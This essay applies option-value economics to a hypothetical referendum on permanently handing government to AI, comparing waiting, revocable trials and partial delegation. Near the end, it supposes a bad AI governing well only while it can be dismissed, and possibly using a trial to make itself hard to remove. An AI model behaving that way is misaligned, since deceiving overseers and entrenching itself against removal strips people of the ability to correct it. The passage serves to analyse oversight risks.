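By waiting, the country gives up one period of AI rule, with an expected value of 2. In return, it avoids a loss of 10 in the second period if AI rule turns out to be bad. The chance of that is 0.4, so avoiding the loss is worth 4. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, Graham-Tomasi (1985) calls this amount a "shadow tax" on the irreversible step. It equals the expected loss in the cases where people would reverse their decision if they could. Someone who ignored learning, but had this tax of 4 deducted from the first-period benefit of 2, would also wait.

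The example favors delegation because it has only two periods. Suppose AI rule would last ten periods and people would still learn the truth after one. Delegating now would be worth 10 × 2 = 20, and waiting would be worth 9 × 6 = 54. Waiting still gives up only one period of AI rule, but a mistaken delegation would last nine periods after people discover it, instead of one. Discounting favors delegation. In the two-period example, if people value the second period at a fraction β of the first, delegating is worth 2 + 2β and waiting is worth 6β, so waiting is better only if β is more than one half.

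### Two measures of the same option

In finance, a call option gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. An owner who uses the option today gets today's profit but gives up the chance to see where the price goes before deciding. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied this reasoning to business investments in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. A company that can build a factory holds something like a call option, which economists call a real option, and building the factory uses it up.

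*Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) works through the example of a factory that costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will either rise to $300 or fall to $100, with equal probability, and then stay there. The interest rate is 10%. Building now has a net present value of $600, so a company that had to choose now or never would build. But if it waits a year and builds only if the price rises, the opportunity is worth $773. The company should therefore wait, and the real option value is $773 − $600 = $173.

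The quasi-option value of the same factory is $227. If a company waited a year without learning the new price, the project would be worth $545 today. Learning the price raises this to $773 (the $1 discrepancy is due to rounding). The two measures differ because they start from different baselines.

In *What's the Option?*, Traeger (2013) explains that quasi-option value is the value of learning, given that the decision-maker has postponed the project, whereas the Dixit–Pindyck value is the net value of postponing, given that the decision-maker will learn. Traeger connects the two through the simple option value, which is what the chance to act later is worth if no news arrives. In the referendum, the simple option value is 2, because waiting and then delegating without news is worth 2 and never delegating is worth 0.

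Each measure has its own decision rule. With quasi-option value, the country should delegate now only if

net present value > quasi-option value + simple option value

In the example, delegating would require 4 > 4 + 2, which is false, so the country should wait. Both terms on the right are needed. Comparing the net present value of 4 with only the quasi-option value of 4 would suggest that delegating and waiting are equally good, when waiting is better by 2.

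The rule for real option value involves less arithmetic. If the value is positive, the country should wait. If it is zero, the country uses the ordinary test and delegates if the net present value is positive. In the example, the real option value is 2, so the country should wait.

Traeger also gives a general formula that links the measures:

real option value = quasi-option value + simple option value − [net present value]₊ − [*L*(0) − *L*(1)]₋

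The plus sign changes negative numbers to zero, and the minus sign changes positive numbers to zero. The net present value is 4. The difference *L*(0) − *L*(1) is 6 − 4 = 2, which counts as zero because it is positive. The formula gives 4 + 2 − 4 − 0 = 2, as it should.

The measures differ more as AI rule becomes more likely to be good. All other values in this table are the same as in the example. A country that waits without learning hands control to AI only if doing so is better on average.

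| Chance that AI rule is good | Delegate now | Wait without learning | Wait and learn | Quasi-option value | Real option value | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | Wait |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Wait |
| 0.6 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 | Wait |
| 0.7 | 8 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 0 | Delegate now |
| 0.8 | 12 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 0 | Delegate now |

Under the ordinary test, the country should delegate if the chance that AI rule is good exceeds one half. If the country can wait and learn, that chance must exceed two thirds. Irreversibility therefore raises the standard for delegating but doesn't rule it out. When AI rule is unlikely to be good, the two measures agree. When the chance that it is good is 0.7 or 0.8, the quasi-option value is still positive, because a country that had waited would benefit from learning, but it is too small to justify waiting.

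The finance paper concludes that quasi-option value has little practical use, because it can give bad advice without a correction and is equivalent to the real options method with one. Another complaint is that quasi-option value doesn't respond to immediate benefits. If the first country to delegate received a one-off bonus worth 1, the real option value would fall from 2 to 1, as it should, but the quasi-option value would stay at 4. Traeger is more favorable. He agrees that the Dixit–Pindyck value is probably the more straightforward decision rule, but thinks quasi-option value and simple option value together give a clearer view of the trade-off.

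Real option value seems the better measure of what a voter gives up by voting yes, because it already subtracts the benefits of delegating early. Any further reason for delegating at once, including curiosity, would justify doing so only if it favored acting now over waiting by more than 2. Quasi-option value is more useful for deciding whether to pay for research on AI rule during the wait.

Economists don't use these names consistently. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, defines quasi-option value as the expected value of waiting minus the value of the better immediate commitment. By that definition, the referendum has a quasi-option value of 2, which Traeger would call the Dixit–Pindyck value.

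The OECD also warns analysts not to add quasi-option value to a project's other benefits as if it were a separate benefit like clean air. Quasi-option value is a gain from making the decision in a better way. A voter who has compared 6 with 4 has already counted that gain and should not add anything to the 6.

Few studies have estimated how large these values are in practice. The OECD describes work on Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, who found that uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. Corrigan, Kling and Zhao got a much larger figure when they asked 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa. The answers implied that, to commit now instead of waiting a year to learn more, people required compensation of over 75% of their average willingness to pay for the improvement. These studies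 are too few, and their results too different, to infer a figure for AI government.

### What the result depends on

Waiting is better in the example because delegation is irreversible, people are uncertain about it, and they learn the truth in time to act on it. The numbers change if any of these conditions fails.

Suppose the country could dismiss the AI after one period without loss. It would expect a payoff of 2 in the first period. It would then learn whether AI rule was good and keep the AI only if it was, which adds an expected 6. Delegating now would be worth 8, compared with 6 for waiting, so the country should delegate. This information would still add 4 to the value of waiting, but it would add 4 to the value of delegating too, because the country could act on it either way.

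Dismissing the AI would probably cause some loss. If that loss is *c* and the country bears it only when AI rule turns out to be bad, delegating now is worth 8 − 0.4*c*. When *c* is 5, delegating is worth 6, the same as waiting. When *c* is 10 or more, the country gains nothing by dismissing even a bad AI, so delegating is worth 4, just as if dismissal were impossible.

Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, make the same point about a steel mill on the shore of a lake. The decision to build it is physically reversible, because the owners could later convert the mill into a bowling alley that doesn't pollute. But option value depends on whether reversing the decision could ever be worthwhile. The same distinction applies to taking back power from an AI.

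If there is no uncertainty, waiting has no advantage. Suppose everyone knew that AI rule was worth exactly 2 per period. Delegating now would be worth 4, waiting would be worth 2, and the quasi-option value would be zero. The quasi-option value can also be zero when there is uncertainty. If AI rule might be worth 1 or 3 per period, with equal probability, people would learn something by waiting, but they would delegate in both cases. Graham-Tomasi notes that the prospect of learning doesn't affect a decision if nothing people could learn would show it to be wrong.

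The third condition is that people learn in time. If no news arrives before the second period, waiting is worth 2 and delegating is worth 4, so the country should delegate now. News that comes after the country has delegated is also useless if nobody can act on it. According to Fisher and Hanemann, information has economic value only if there is flexibility.

Real information would be imperfect. Suppose a commission studies AI rule during the first period, and its verdict is correct with probability *q*, whether AI rule is good or bad. If the country follows the verdict, waiting is worth

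0.6 × *q* × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − *q*) × 10 = 10*q* − 4

If the commission is always right (*q* = 1), waiting is worth 6, as before. At *q* = 0.8, waiting is worth 4, the same as delegating now, so the commission must be right more than 80% of the time to justify the wait. At *q* = 0.6, following the commission is worth 2, the same as ignoring it and delegating in the second period.

This requirement is hard to meet. Forecasts of growth and crime might meet it, but voters may doubt that anyone can predict so reliably whether they would be glad of AI rule. Anyone arguing for waiting therefore needs to explain where the information will come from, as well as showing that people are ignorant now and that delegation is permanent.

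The result is also easiest to prove for an all-or-nothing choice, but a country might hand over only taxation, or a tenth of its decisions each year. Graham-Tomasi shows that, under fairly standard assumptions, people who expect to learn should still take less of the irreversible step in the first period. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, this effect holds more widely than economists have generally recognised, but it fails when people are sufficiently unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

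### When waiting is irreversible too

A country that waits keeps both of its options, more or less, when the decision is about wild land, but this may not be true in other cases. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, points out that environmental policy involves two kinds of irreversibility that work in opposite directions. If a government orders power stations to install expensive pollution filters, the owners can't recover the cost, which is a reason to wait for better evidence. But greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, and damage to ecosystems may be permanent, which is a reason to act early. Conventional analysis that leaves out both effects could therefore lead a government to act too early or too late.

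Fisher and Hanemann studied a case where the irreversible mistake is failing to act. A polluted lake may lose its trout, and if another species takes their place, the trout don't return even after the water is clean. A government that controls pollution now can relax the controls later if they prove unnecessary, but one that lets pollution continue may be unable to repair the damage. The prospect of learning more therefore strengthens the case for acting now. Their general method is to compare how much future information would be worth after each choice.

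In the referendum, a no vote could close off options in two ways. First, the country could lose the chance to delegate, perhaps because the developer withdraws its offer. If the probability of this is *k*, waiting is worth 6 × (1 − *k*), so it is no better than delegating now once *k* reaches one third. If the offer is certain to disappear, as in Paul's vampire story, waiting is worth 0 and the country should accept.

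The other possibility is that the country loses the ability to refuse. Ministers and officials might come to rely on AI so heavily during the first period that AI rule arrives whatever people have learned about it. If the probability of this is *m*, waiting is worth 6 × (1 − *m*) + 2 × *m*, or 6 − 4*m*, which falls to 4 when *m* is one half. A no vote then delays AI rule but preserves little choice. Voters who want to keep the option would also have to keep the people and institutions that can govern without AI.

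Delay can have other downsides, such as harm that better government would have prevented. The example includes only the 2 that the country expects to lose by spending one period without AI rule.

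## If only living under AI rule can teach us, is there still a reason to hold back?

Waiting was worth 6 in the example only because people learned the truth about AI rule while they waited. If Paul is right, voters can learn what life under an AI government is like only by living under one, so another decade of research and forecasts would leave them as ignorant of it as they are today.

Curious voters have their strongest argument so far if living under AI rule is the only way to learn about it. A country can learn by waiting, from information that arrives while it postpones the irreversible step, or learn by living, from information that arrives only once the new arrangement is in place. If everything that matters about AI rule comes from learning by living, the quasi-option value is zero. The value of waiting falls to 2, while a country that delegates at once gets 4 and satisfies its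 curiosity sooner.

The argument can succeed even if waiting teaches people something. Suppose that people who wait learn the truth with probability *w* and otherwise learn nothing. Waiting is then worth

6*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2 + 4*w*

which is more than 4 only if *w* is more than one half. Research and forecasts would have to settle the question more often than not, and on Paul's view they can't settle the part about what it is like.

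### Knowledge that arrives too late

The argument seems right about waiting, but it leaves out what people could do with their knowledge. Permanent delegation is worth 4 whatever voters learn from it, because they can't act on the knowledge.

This follows from a general result about information. Suppose someone is choosing between several options. Let *U*(*x*, θ) be the value of option *x* when the unknown fact is θ, and let *x*₀ be the option they would choose with no further evidence. If they first see some evidence *s*, the best option in light of *s* must be at least as good as *x*₀:

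max E[*U*(*x*, θ) | *s*] ≥ E[*U*(*x*₀, θ) | *s*]

This is true for every *s*, so it is also true on average. The average of the right-hand side over everything they might see is E[*U*(*x*₀, θ)], which is what they expected before seeing any evidence. So

E[max E[*U*(*x*, θ) | *s*]] − E[*U*(*x*₀, θ)] ≥ 0

The left-hand side is the decision value of the information, which is how much it can improve later choices. It is never negative, because people can always ignore what they learn. But if *x*₀ is the only option left, both terms are the same and the decision value is zero.

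The statistician I.J. Good published the best-known proof of the general result in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) gives a more general version.

A related theorem, from Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), compares two sources of evidence. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that one source is at least as informative as another if everyone who updates their beliefs correctly can do at least as well with it, whatever they have to decide. When only one option is left, all sources are equally useful, so fifty years under an AI government that could not be removed would be no more useful for deciding whether to keep it than a coin toss.

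Good's result has exceptions. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists the conditions the result depends on, including that people's choices don't affect the facts they are unsure about, and that their later choices are consistent with their earlier plans. A transformative experience could break the second condition by changing what people want. Pruss (2026) raises another difficulty, about experiments that nobody can perform without learning the result. Living under AI rule is surely one of these. Such exceptions could reduce the value of learning for people who still have a choice, but they don't help the case for permanent delegation, which leaves people with only one option, so learning can't make their choice better or worse.

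What people learn after an irrevocable step may still be worth having for its own sake, which is the revelatory value Paul describes. They could also use the knowledge in decisions they still control, such as whether to emigrate or how parliament should use its remaining powers. A voter can count both as real benefits. But nobody could use the knowledge to decide whether the AI should keep governing, the decision it bears on most directly.

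### A trial that people can end

So far the curious voter has compared permanent delegation only with waiting. A revocable trial is a third course.

If the trial lasts one period and people can end it without loss, it is worth 2 + 6 = 8, the same as the AI that the country could dismiss in the earlier example. Permanent delegation is worth 4. The difference of 4 is the value of the option to end AI rule, which a vote for permanence gives up.

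Curiosity doesn't reduce the trial's lead over permanent delegation. Suppose a voter values finding out what AI rule is like at *R*. They find out in either case, so the trial is worth 8 + *R* and permanent delegation is worth 4 + *R*. The difference is 4 whatever the value of *R*, so the desire to find out, however strong, gives the voter no reason to prefer permanent rule to a trial.

The case for a trial is even clearer when people expect AI rule to be bad. If the chance that it is good is only 0.4, permanent delegation has an expected value of −2 in each period, or −4 in total. A trial also has an expected value of −2 in the first period, but in the second its expected value is 0.4 × 10 = 4, for a total of 2. Never delegating is worth 0. It therefore makes sense for people to try something they expect to dislike, provided they can stop.

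| Chance that AI rule is good | Permanent delegation | Revocable trial | Lead of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −12 | −4 | 8 |
| 0.3 | −8 | −1 | 7 |
| 0.4 | −4 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 12 | 14 | 2 |

These figures leave out revelatory value. Without it, the trial is better than never delegating if the chance of good AI rule is above one third, while permanent delegation is better only if the chance is above one half.

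Curiosity can matter near the lower threshold. When the chance is 0.3, the trial is worth −1, so a voter who values the discovery at more than 1 should support it. That voter would have to value the discovery at more than 8 for permanent rule to be better than no AI rule, and even then the trial would be better by 7. In this example, curiosity can be a good reason to try AI rule but never to make it permanent.

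The trial's advantage grows with time. Over ten periods, permanent delegation is worth 20, while a one-period trial followed by a free choice is worth 2 + 9 × 6 = 56.

A trial also can't do worse than permanent delegation here, even if it teaches people nothing. With a 0.6 chance of good AI rule, a country that had learned nothing would keep the AI and get 4.

This assumes that people could end the trial without losing anything, and that it would reveal as much as permanent AI rule. If it revealed only a fraction *f* of what a voter wanted to know, *R* would not cancel completely, and permanent delegation would be better for that voter if (1 − *f*)*R* was more than 4. So a defender of permanence would need to name something important that people can discover only by giving up the way back.

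### Small steps that can't be undone

If a revocable trial is not available, a country could still hand over part of its government permanently, watch what happens, and then decide about the rest. Environmental economists have studied this kind of choice, where people learn by taking part of an irreversible step.

The discussion began in 1984, when the economist A. Myrick Freeman pointed out that people can sometimes learn about a development only by doing some of it. He also concluded that quasi-option value, the value of being able to learn before deciding, could be negative. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled*, replied that he had confused it with the net benefit of preservation. Quasi-option value is never negative, but the net benefit of preservation can be, and then people should develop now.

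They accepted Freeman's other point. If people can learn only by developing, they wrote, "it surely requires no algebra" to see that the case for some development is stronger. But they thought the practical importance of this point depended on whether development is the only way to learn, and on how much development is needed. Finding out whether there is oil off the California coast requires drilling exploratory wells, but scientists can usually study what a forest is worth without developing it.

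How much people need to do makes a large difference. Freeman assumed that any development at all, however small, reveals everything. Suppose the country permanently hands over a share *d* of its government in the first period, costs and benefits are proportional to the share, and any share reveals whether AI rule is good. The expected value is

2*d* + 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10*d* = 6 − 2*d*

This is highest when *d* is as small as possible. The country would hand over something like one town's parking fines, learn the truth, and, if the AI were bad, be stuck with it only in that town. It would get nearly 6, compared with 4 for handing over everything.

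Nobody would learn much about AI government from parking fines, though. Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, assume more plausibly that the chance of learning rises with the amount people develop. In the referendum, suppose that the chance of learning the truth equals the share handed over, and that a country which learns nothing delegates the rest in the second period. The expected value becomes

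2*d* + *d*(6 − 4*d*) + 2(1 − *d*) = 2 + 6*d* − 4*d*²

The best share to hand over is now three quarters, which has a value of 4.25. A country that could learn only by living under AI rule should therefore hand over most of its government at once. Keeping the last quarter back would gain it only 0.25 compared with handing over everything.

Real countries would probably learn partly by waiting and partly by living under some AI rule. Attanasi and Montesano separate two values. The waiting value is what people gain from being able to learn by waiting, compared with having no way to learn. The testing value is the further gain from also being able to learn by developing.

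Suppose a country has a 0.5 chance of learning the truth by waiting. Waiting is worth 4, the same as delegating at once, so the waiting value is zero. If handing over a share *d* raises the chance of learning to 0.5 + 0.5*d*, the best share is one half, which is worth 4.5, so the testing value is 0.5. If people could learn only by delegating, with a chance of 0.5*d*, the country would do best to hand over everything, and the testing value would be zero.

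In Attanasi and Montesano's general model, too, the testing value rises with the chance of learning by waiting. In the example, people who may learn anyway can give up less and still have a good chance of learning in time.

They also find that the chance to test often leads people to preserve more, even though testing destroys something. This happens when waiting means giving up a lot, because people who couldn't test would develop everything immediately. In the example where voters can't learn by waiting, they would hand over the whole government if they couldn't test either, but they keep a quarter of it if they can test.

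The need to learn by living under AI rule weakens the case for waiting and can justify some irreversible steps. But the best irreversible test in these last two examples is worth 4.25 or 4.5, while the revocable trial is worth 8. Making the first step reversible, if people can, matters much more than getting its size right.

### How fast should an economy adopt AI?

Two recent economic models lead to different advice about adopting AI, mainly because they are based on different assumptions about how people learn. Both are about businesses and regulators, but the reasoning also applies to governments.

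Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy with many sectors. Each sector can switch to a new technology, such as generative AI, whose productivity grows faster than the old one's. The technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, an outcome they call a disaster. If this happens, some of the sectors already using it can't switch back.

Call the probability that a disaster is coming μ, its yearly rate of arrival λ, and the chance that a sector can't switch back η. When damages are large, a sector should adopt the technology if

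current gain > μ × λ × η × loss from being unable to switch back

As long as no disaster happens, μ falls and the technology's advantage grows, so adoption becomes worthwhile in one sector after another, starting with those where the possible damage is smallest.

In their illustration, μ starts at 20%, η is one half, and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive. The damage in each sector is between one and five times what that sector produces. By their formula, people should lower μ to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3% after 40. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8% a year instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years.

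Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why people should adopt a more capable technology more slowly, odd as that seems. First, it does more damage when people misuse it. Second, faster growth makes the distant future more important compared with the present, so a delay of a few years matters relatively little.

In this model, people learn equally fast however many sectors adopt AI. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by saying that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, and they leave experimentation to future work.

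Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and asks what happens if people can discover harms only by using AI. The model has two periods. AI brings a benefit *b* and, with probability μ, also causes a larger harm *h*. The more people use AI in the first period, the more likely they are to notice the harm before the second. If adoption is reversible and the second period counts as much as the first, full adoption is worthwhile when

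μ < 2*b* / (*h* + *b*)

The January 2024 draft has a minus sign in this denominator, but the payoffs in its proof give a plus. In the referendum, *b* is 10 and *h* is 20, because AI rule is worth +10 without the harm and −10 with it. A country should then try AI rule unless the chance that it is bad is above the threshold of two thirds. This is the same result as for the revocable trial.

Gans then compares each case with one in which people can't learn at all. An optimist here is someone who would adopt AI even without learning, and a pessimist is someone who wouldn't.

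| How people learn | Reversible adoption | Irreversible adoption |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down, and some pessimists speed up |
| In the lab | No change | Optimists slow down, and pessimists don't change |

With the referendum's original numbers, an optimistic country that can't reverse its decision should hand over three quarters of its government, as in the testing example. In Gans's model, even a mildly pessimistic country should hand over part of its government, which is a more uncomfortable result for anyone who wants to hold back. If the chance that AI rule is good is 0.48, a country that couldn't learn would never delegate, but one that can learn should irrevocably hand over about 46% of its government to find out more. Doing so is worth about 0.7, while a revocable trial at the same odds would be worth 4.4.

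Gans points out that lab tests work well for products such as medicines but are less reliable when the effects depend on how people respond. A social media algorithm, for example, might seem harmless at first but change people's behaviour once it is widely used. AI government seems to be a similar case, since much of what matters is how citizens would behave after years without elections that decide who taxes and polices them. Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption about learning fits the dangers that researchers can find in advance, such as security flaws.

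According to a summary from Economic Policy, the journal that published Gans's paper, the precautionary argument is "turned on its head" when people can assess harms only through real-world use. That goes too far for a decision nobody can reverse, because Gans shows that optimists should still be cautious in that case, and supporters of permanent AI rule are presumably optimists. The case for speeding up is strongest when people can reverse their decision. In the newspaper article *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) recommends small experiments while people can still limit the damage.

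Other economists have proposed similar policies. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, suggest letting a regulator require an experiment with a new algorithm before deciding whether to release or withdraw it. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a regulator can improve on an unregulated market by letting sectors with low potential damage adopt a new technology freely and making the others wait. A government might likewise let an AI run the national parks for some years before considering whether to let it run the police.

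### Pilots in business

Companies face a smaller version of this choice when they decide whether to rebuild their operations around AI. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) uses illustrative numbers to model a company that can deploy AI fully, run a pilot or wait. Tewari works for a firm that invests in AI.

The model has two dates, and AI will probably have improved by the second. If the company deploys AI fully at the first date, it pays a large cost that it can't recover. It earns money immediately and learns something, but the installed system captures only part of the later improvement in AI. Waiting costs nothing, but the company learns nothing about using AI. A pilot has a small cost and earns nothing, but the company gets better at using AI. If the company ran a pilot or waited, at the second date it sees how good AI has become and deploys it only if doing so is profitable.

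Tewari derives six results:

- Greater uncertainty about future AI makes waiting and piloting more valuable, because the company can decline to deploy if AI disappoints. It doesn't change the value of deploying now.
- Faster expected progress can make deploying now less attractive than waiting, if the installed system would miss most of the improvement.
- A pilot is better than waiting only if it adds more to the expected value of the later decision than it costs.
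- If a pilot teaches enough, it is better than both waiting and deploying.
- Deploying now can still be best if the system is modular enough to capture most later improvements.
- Learning that comes from full deployment favors deploying, while learning that comes from a pilot favors piloting.

In one example, AI's expected level rises from 1 to 1.8, and the installed system captures 20% of the improvement. The pilot is worth 0.117, compared with 0.014 for waiting and −0.098 for deploying. The pilot's value includes a deduction of 0.12 for running it, and the pilot would still be better than waiting with any deduction up to about 0.22. If the system could capture 80% of the improvement, deploying would be worth 0.358 and would be the best choice.

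The referendum example leaves this out. A country that permanently installed one AI system might be unable to replace it with a better one, which would be another cost of permanence unless the system could improve itself or the amendment allowed for successors. On the other hand, if most of what people need to know comes only from full AI government, Tewari's last result counts against a small pilot.

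A business pilot also has a different purpose from a trial of AI rule. Tewari assumes that the company knows in advance how much it will learn, and that the lessons make later deployment more profitable. Voters would use a trial to find out whether they want AI rule at all. But like a pilot in Tewari's account, the trial is valuable only if its lessons still apply when the larger decision comes. A company can run an impressive demonstration and learn nothing it can use later. Similarly, a country could enjoy several years of AI rule that it was free to end, and learn little about living under AI rule that it could not end.

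## Can a trial that people may end show what permanent AI rule is like?

In the example, a trial is worth 8 and permanent delegation only 4, provided that the trial teaches people everything they need to know about AI rule. The best objection to preferring a trial is that it can't do this, because having no way out may be part of what permanent AI rule is like. A journalist who spends a week in a prison cell learns how the food tastes and how loud the corridors are at night, but goes home at the end of the week, unlike someone serving a life sentence. Similarly, people who can dismiss an AI government may never find out what it is like to live under one they can't dismiss.

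### Babysitters, parents and spouses

Philosophers have had a similar disagreement about parenthood. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Meena Krishnamurthy argues that babysitting, or even raising a cat, has enough in common with parenthood to teach people something about it. Amy Kind thinks that people with good imaginations can build gradually on the experience of babysitting to imagine being a parent. If they are right, people who had lived through a trial of AI rule could imagine permanent AI rule.

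Paul replies to a related argument by saying that someone whose earlier experience was similar enough to parenthood already knew what being a parent was like, so the earlier experience was the transformative one. This reply is awkward for a defender of permanent AI rule. If a trial is similar enough to permanent rule, people learn what permanent rule is like during the trial, and permanence adds little. If it isn't, the defender has to explain how the lack of an exit alone could make such a large difference.

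A babysitter goes home after a few hours, isn't the child's parent and may hardly know the child, so comparing babysitting with parenthood can't show how much the ability to leave matters by itself. Foster carers are a better comparison. They can end a placement, but some look after a child for years and come to love the child as a parent would. These carers probably know far more about parenthood than babysitters do, which suggests that time and responsibility account for much of the difference. A trial of AI rule could provide both while still allowing people to end it.

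Marriage is a better example for the objection. Some couples who have lived together for five years, and know each other's habits with money and washing-up, find that marriage feels different even though their days are much the same. Commitment can also change what people do. Someone might move abroad for a spouse's job but not for a partner who could leave next month. Similarly, an AI that nobody could dismiss might carry out forty-year plans that an AI facing a referendum would avoid. That would be a real advantage of permanence, but it belongs in the forecast of how well the AI would govern and has nothing to do with curiosity.

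A citizen's position also differs from that of a babysitter or a spouse, because no citizen can dismiss a government alone. Someone whose party has lost every election of their adult life lives under governments they couldn't remove. A person who disliked a trial of AI rule that most people supported would be in much the same position. They would learn a good deal about having no personal way out, but they wouldn't learn what it is like when the majority has none either.

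The encyclopedia also describes a reason the philosopher Sarah Moss gives for caution about evidence from other people. Suppose that half of those who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. Someone who plans to decline one can't put their own chance of a miraculous experience at 50%. Voters deciding whether to make AI rule permanent would have the same problem. Even if 80% of people were glad of AI rule during the trial, the figure could be very different under permanent rule, because everyone in the trial had a way out.

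### What a trial would leave out

A trial could still show a lot. Auditors could compare the AI's budgets with those of earlier governments, and judges could count wrongful arrests. People would find out what it is like to argue with an AI tax office, which jobs disappear, and whether they still bother to follow politics. They would also discover details nobody had thought of. Nomy Arpaly, another philosopher the encyclopedia discusses, attributes many failures to predict an experience to overlooking such details. Few people have considered, for example, that if a giraffe drank coffee, the coffee would be cold before it reached the stomach.

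But a trial could not show people what it is like to live without recourse. During a trial, someone the police treat unfairly could campaign to end AI rule. Under the permanent amendment, they could ask the AI to change its policy but could not vote the AI out.

The feeling of having no way out depends on what people believe and what they want. If the country had an off switch that nobody knew about, life would feel the same as it would without one. People who are happy with an AI government may go years without thinking about whether they could remove it. They would feel the lack of a way out mainly when they wanted to remove it. So a voter who hopes that AI rule will be good, and also wants to discover what it is like to have no way out, may be hoping for two things that rarely occur together.

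A trial also can't show how an AI would behave once people could no longer remove it. People need to know this only if they intend to make its rule permanent, so a country that renewed its trial every ten years and kept the ability to end it would not need to know.

Effects on people born later would also be hard to observe. A five-year trial would produce no adults who had grown up without electing the government that taxes and polices them. A thirty-year trial would produce some, but they would know that people could still end it. Even the voters who approved permanent rule would not have grown up under it, and they would always remember a time before it.

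If the trial teaches people everything they need for the later decision, these missing discoveries must be worth more than 4 to justify permanent rule, which is as much as the country expects to gain from two whole periods of AI government. Much of what the country would learn in return is what it is like to be unable to remove a government, and people who have lived under such governments have already described some of that. Their rulers were human, but a trial would show what rule by AI is like. Living under an AI government that can't be removed might still differ from what those accounts and the trial would suggest. A voter could value learning about that difference at more than 4, though probably few would.

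### The chance that a trial reveals the truth

The price of 4 assumes that the trial always reveals whether AI rule is good. Let *s* be the chance that it does, and suppose that people otherwise learn nothing. In that case they keep the AI, because they still expect it to be better than self-government. The trial is then worth

2 + 6*s* + 2(1 − *s*) = 4 + 4*s*

so its lead over permanent delegation is 4*s*. If AI rule would last ten periods instead of two, and the trial took up the first, the lead would be 36*s*.

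| Chance that the trial reveals the truth (*s*) | Value of the trial | Lead over permanent delegation | Lead over ten periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 2 | 18 |
| 0.75 | 7 | 3 | 27 |
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 36 |

A voter prefers permanent rule if they value what the trial cannot show at more than the trial's lead. In the two-period example, if *s* is 0.25, they need to value it at only a little more than 1. The objection helps the defender of permanence in two ways. It gives permanent rule something that the trial lacks, and it makes the trial less informative if the lack of an exit also affects whether AI rule is good.

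There are several reasons to expect a low *s*. One is that trials are short. In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, a disaster took 20 years on average to arrive. Suppose that the faults of a bad AI government took as long to appear, and were equally likely to appear in any year. A trial of *T* years would then expose a bad AI with probability

1 − e^(−*T*/20)

For a five-year trial this is about 22%, which gives a lead of only 0.9. The trial would have to last about 14 years to have an even chance of exposing a bad AI. (The formula for the lead is the same when only a bad AI can give itself away, because people keep any AI that they haven't caught.)

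If one town tries AI government, its residents still have national courts and a human-led army, and those who dislike the AI can move to the next town. The town may also be unusual. People in places that volunteer probably already trust AI, and a small, rich town may be easy to govern. Even in a national trial, companies and officials might not change how they work for an arrangement that could end in five years.

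The most worrying possibility is that a bad AI behaves well for as long as people can dismiss it. Suppose a bad AI does this with probability *g*. After a trial in which the AI governed well, the chance that it really is good is

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4*g*)

If *g* is one half, good conduct raises the chance from 0.6 to 0.75. If *g* is 1, the chance stays at 0.6 even after years of good government.

If every bad AI behaves well while people can dismiss it, though, the trial period is worth 10 whichever AI they have. If they then give up the exit, they expect 2 in the second period, for a total of 12. If they keep the exit, they get another 10, for a total of 20. Delegating permanently from the start is still worth 4. So the exit can be most valuable when the trial reveals least, because the threat of dismissal makes the AI behave. People who made AI rule permanent because the trial had gone well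 would be removing the threat that made it go well. The exit keeps this value only while the threat is real, and an AI might use a trial to make itself hard to dismiss.

### AI in office and in charge

Some organisations have already given AI a public office or put it in charge of a business. On 11 September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella as minister of state for artificial intelligence. Diella, a digital avatar of a woman in traditional costume, was to oversee public procurement, according to EUISS (2025), the European Union's security research institute. Rama promised that procurement would be completely free of corruption.

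Very little authority changed hands. Two weeks after the announcement, Kayser-Bril reported in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that Diella was not really part of the government. A decree had made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual ministry. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault describes a procurement process in which a human expert reviews Diella's recommendations at each stage before they become official.

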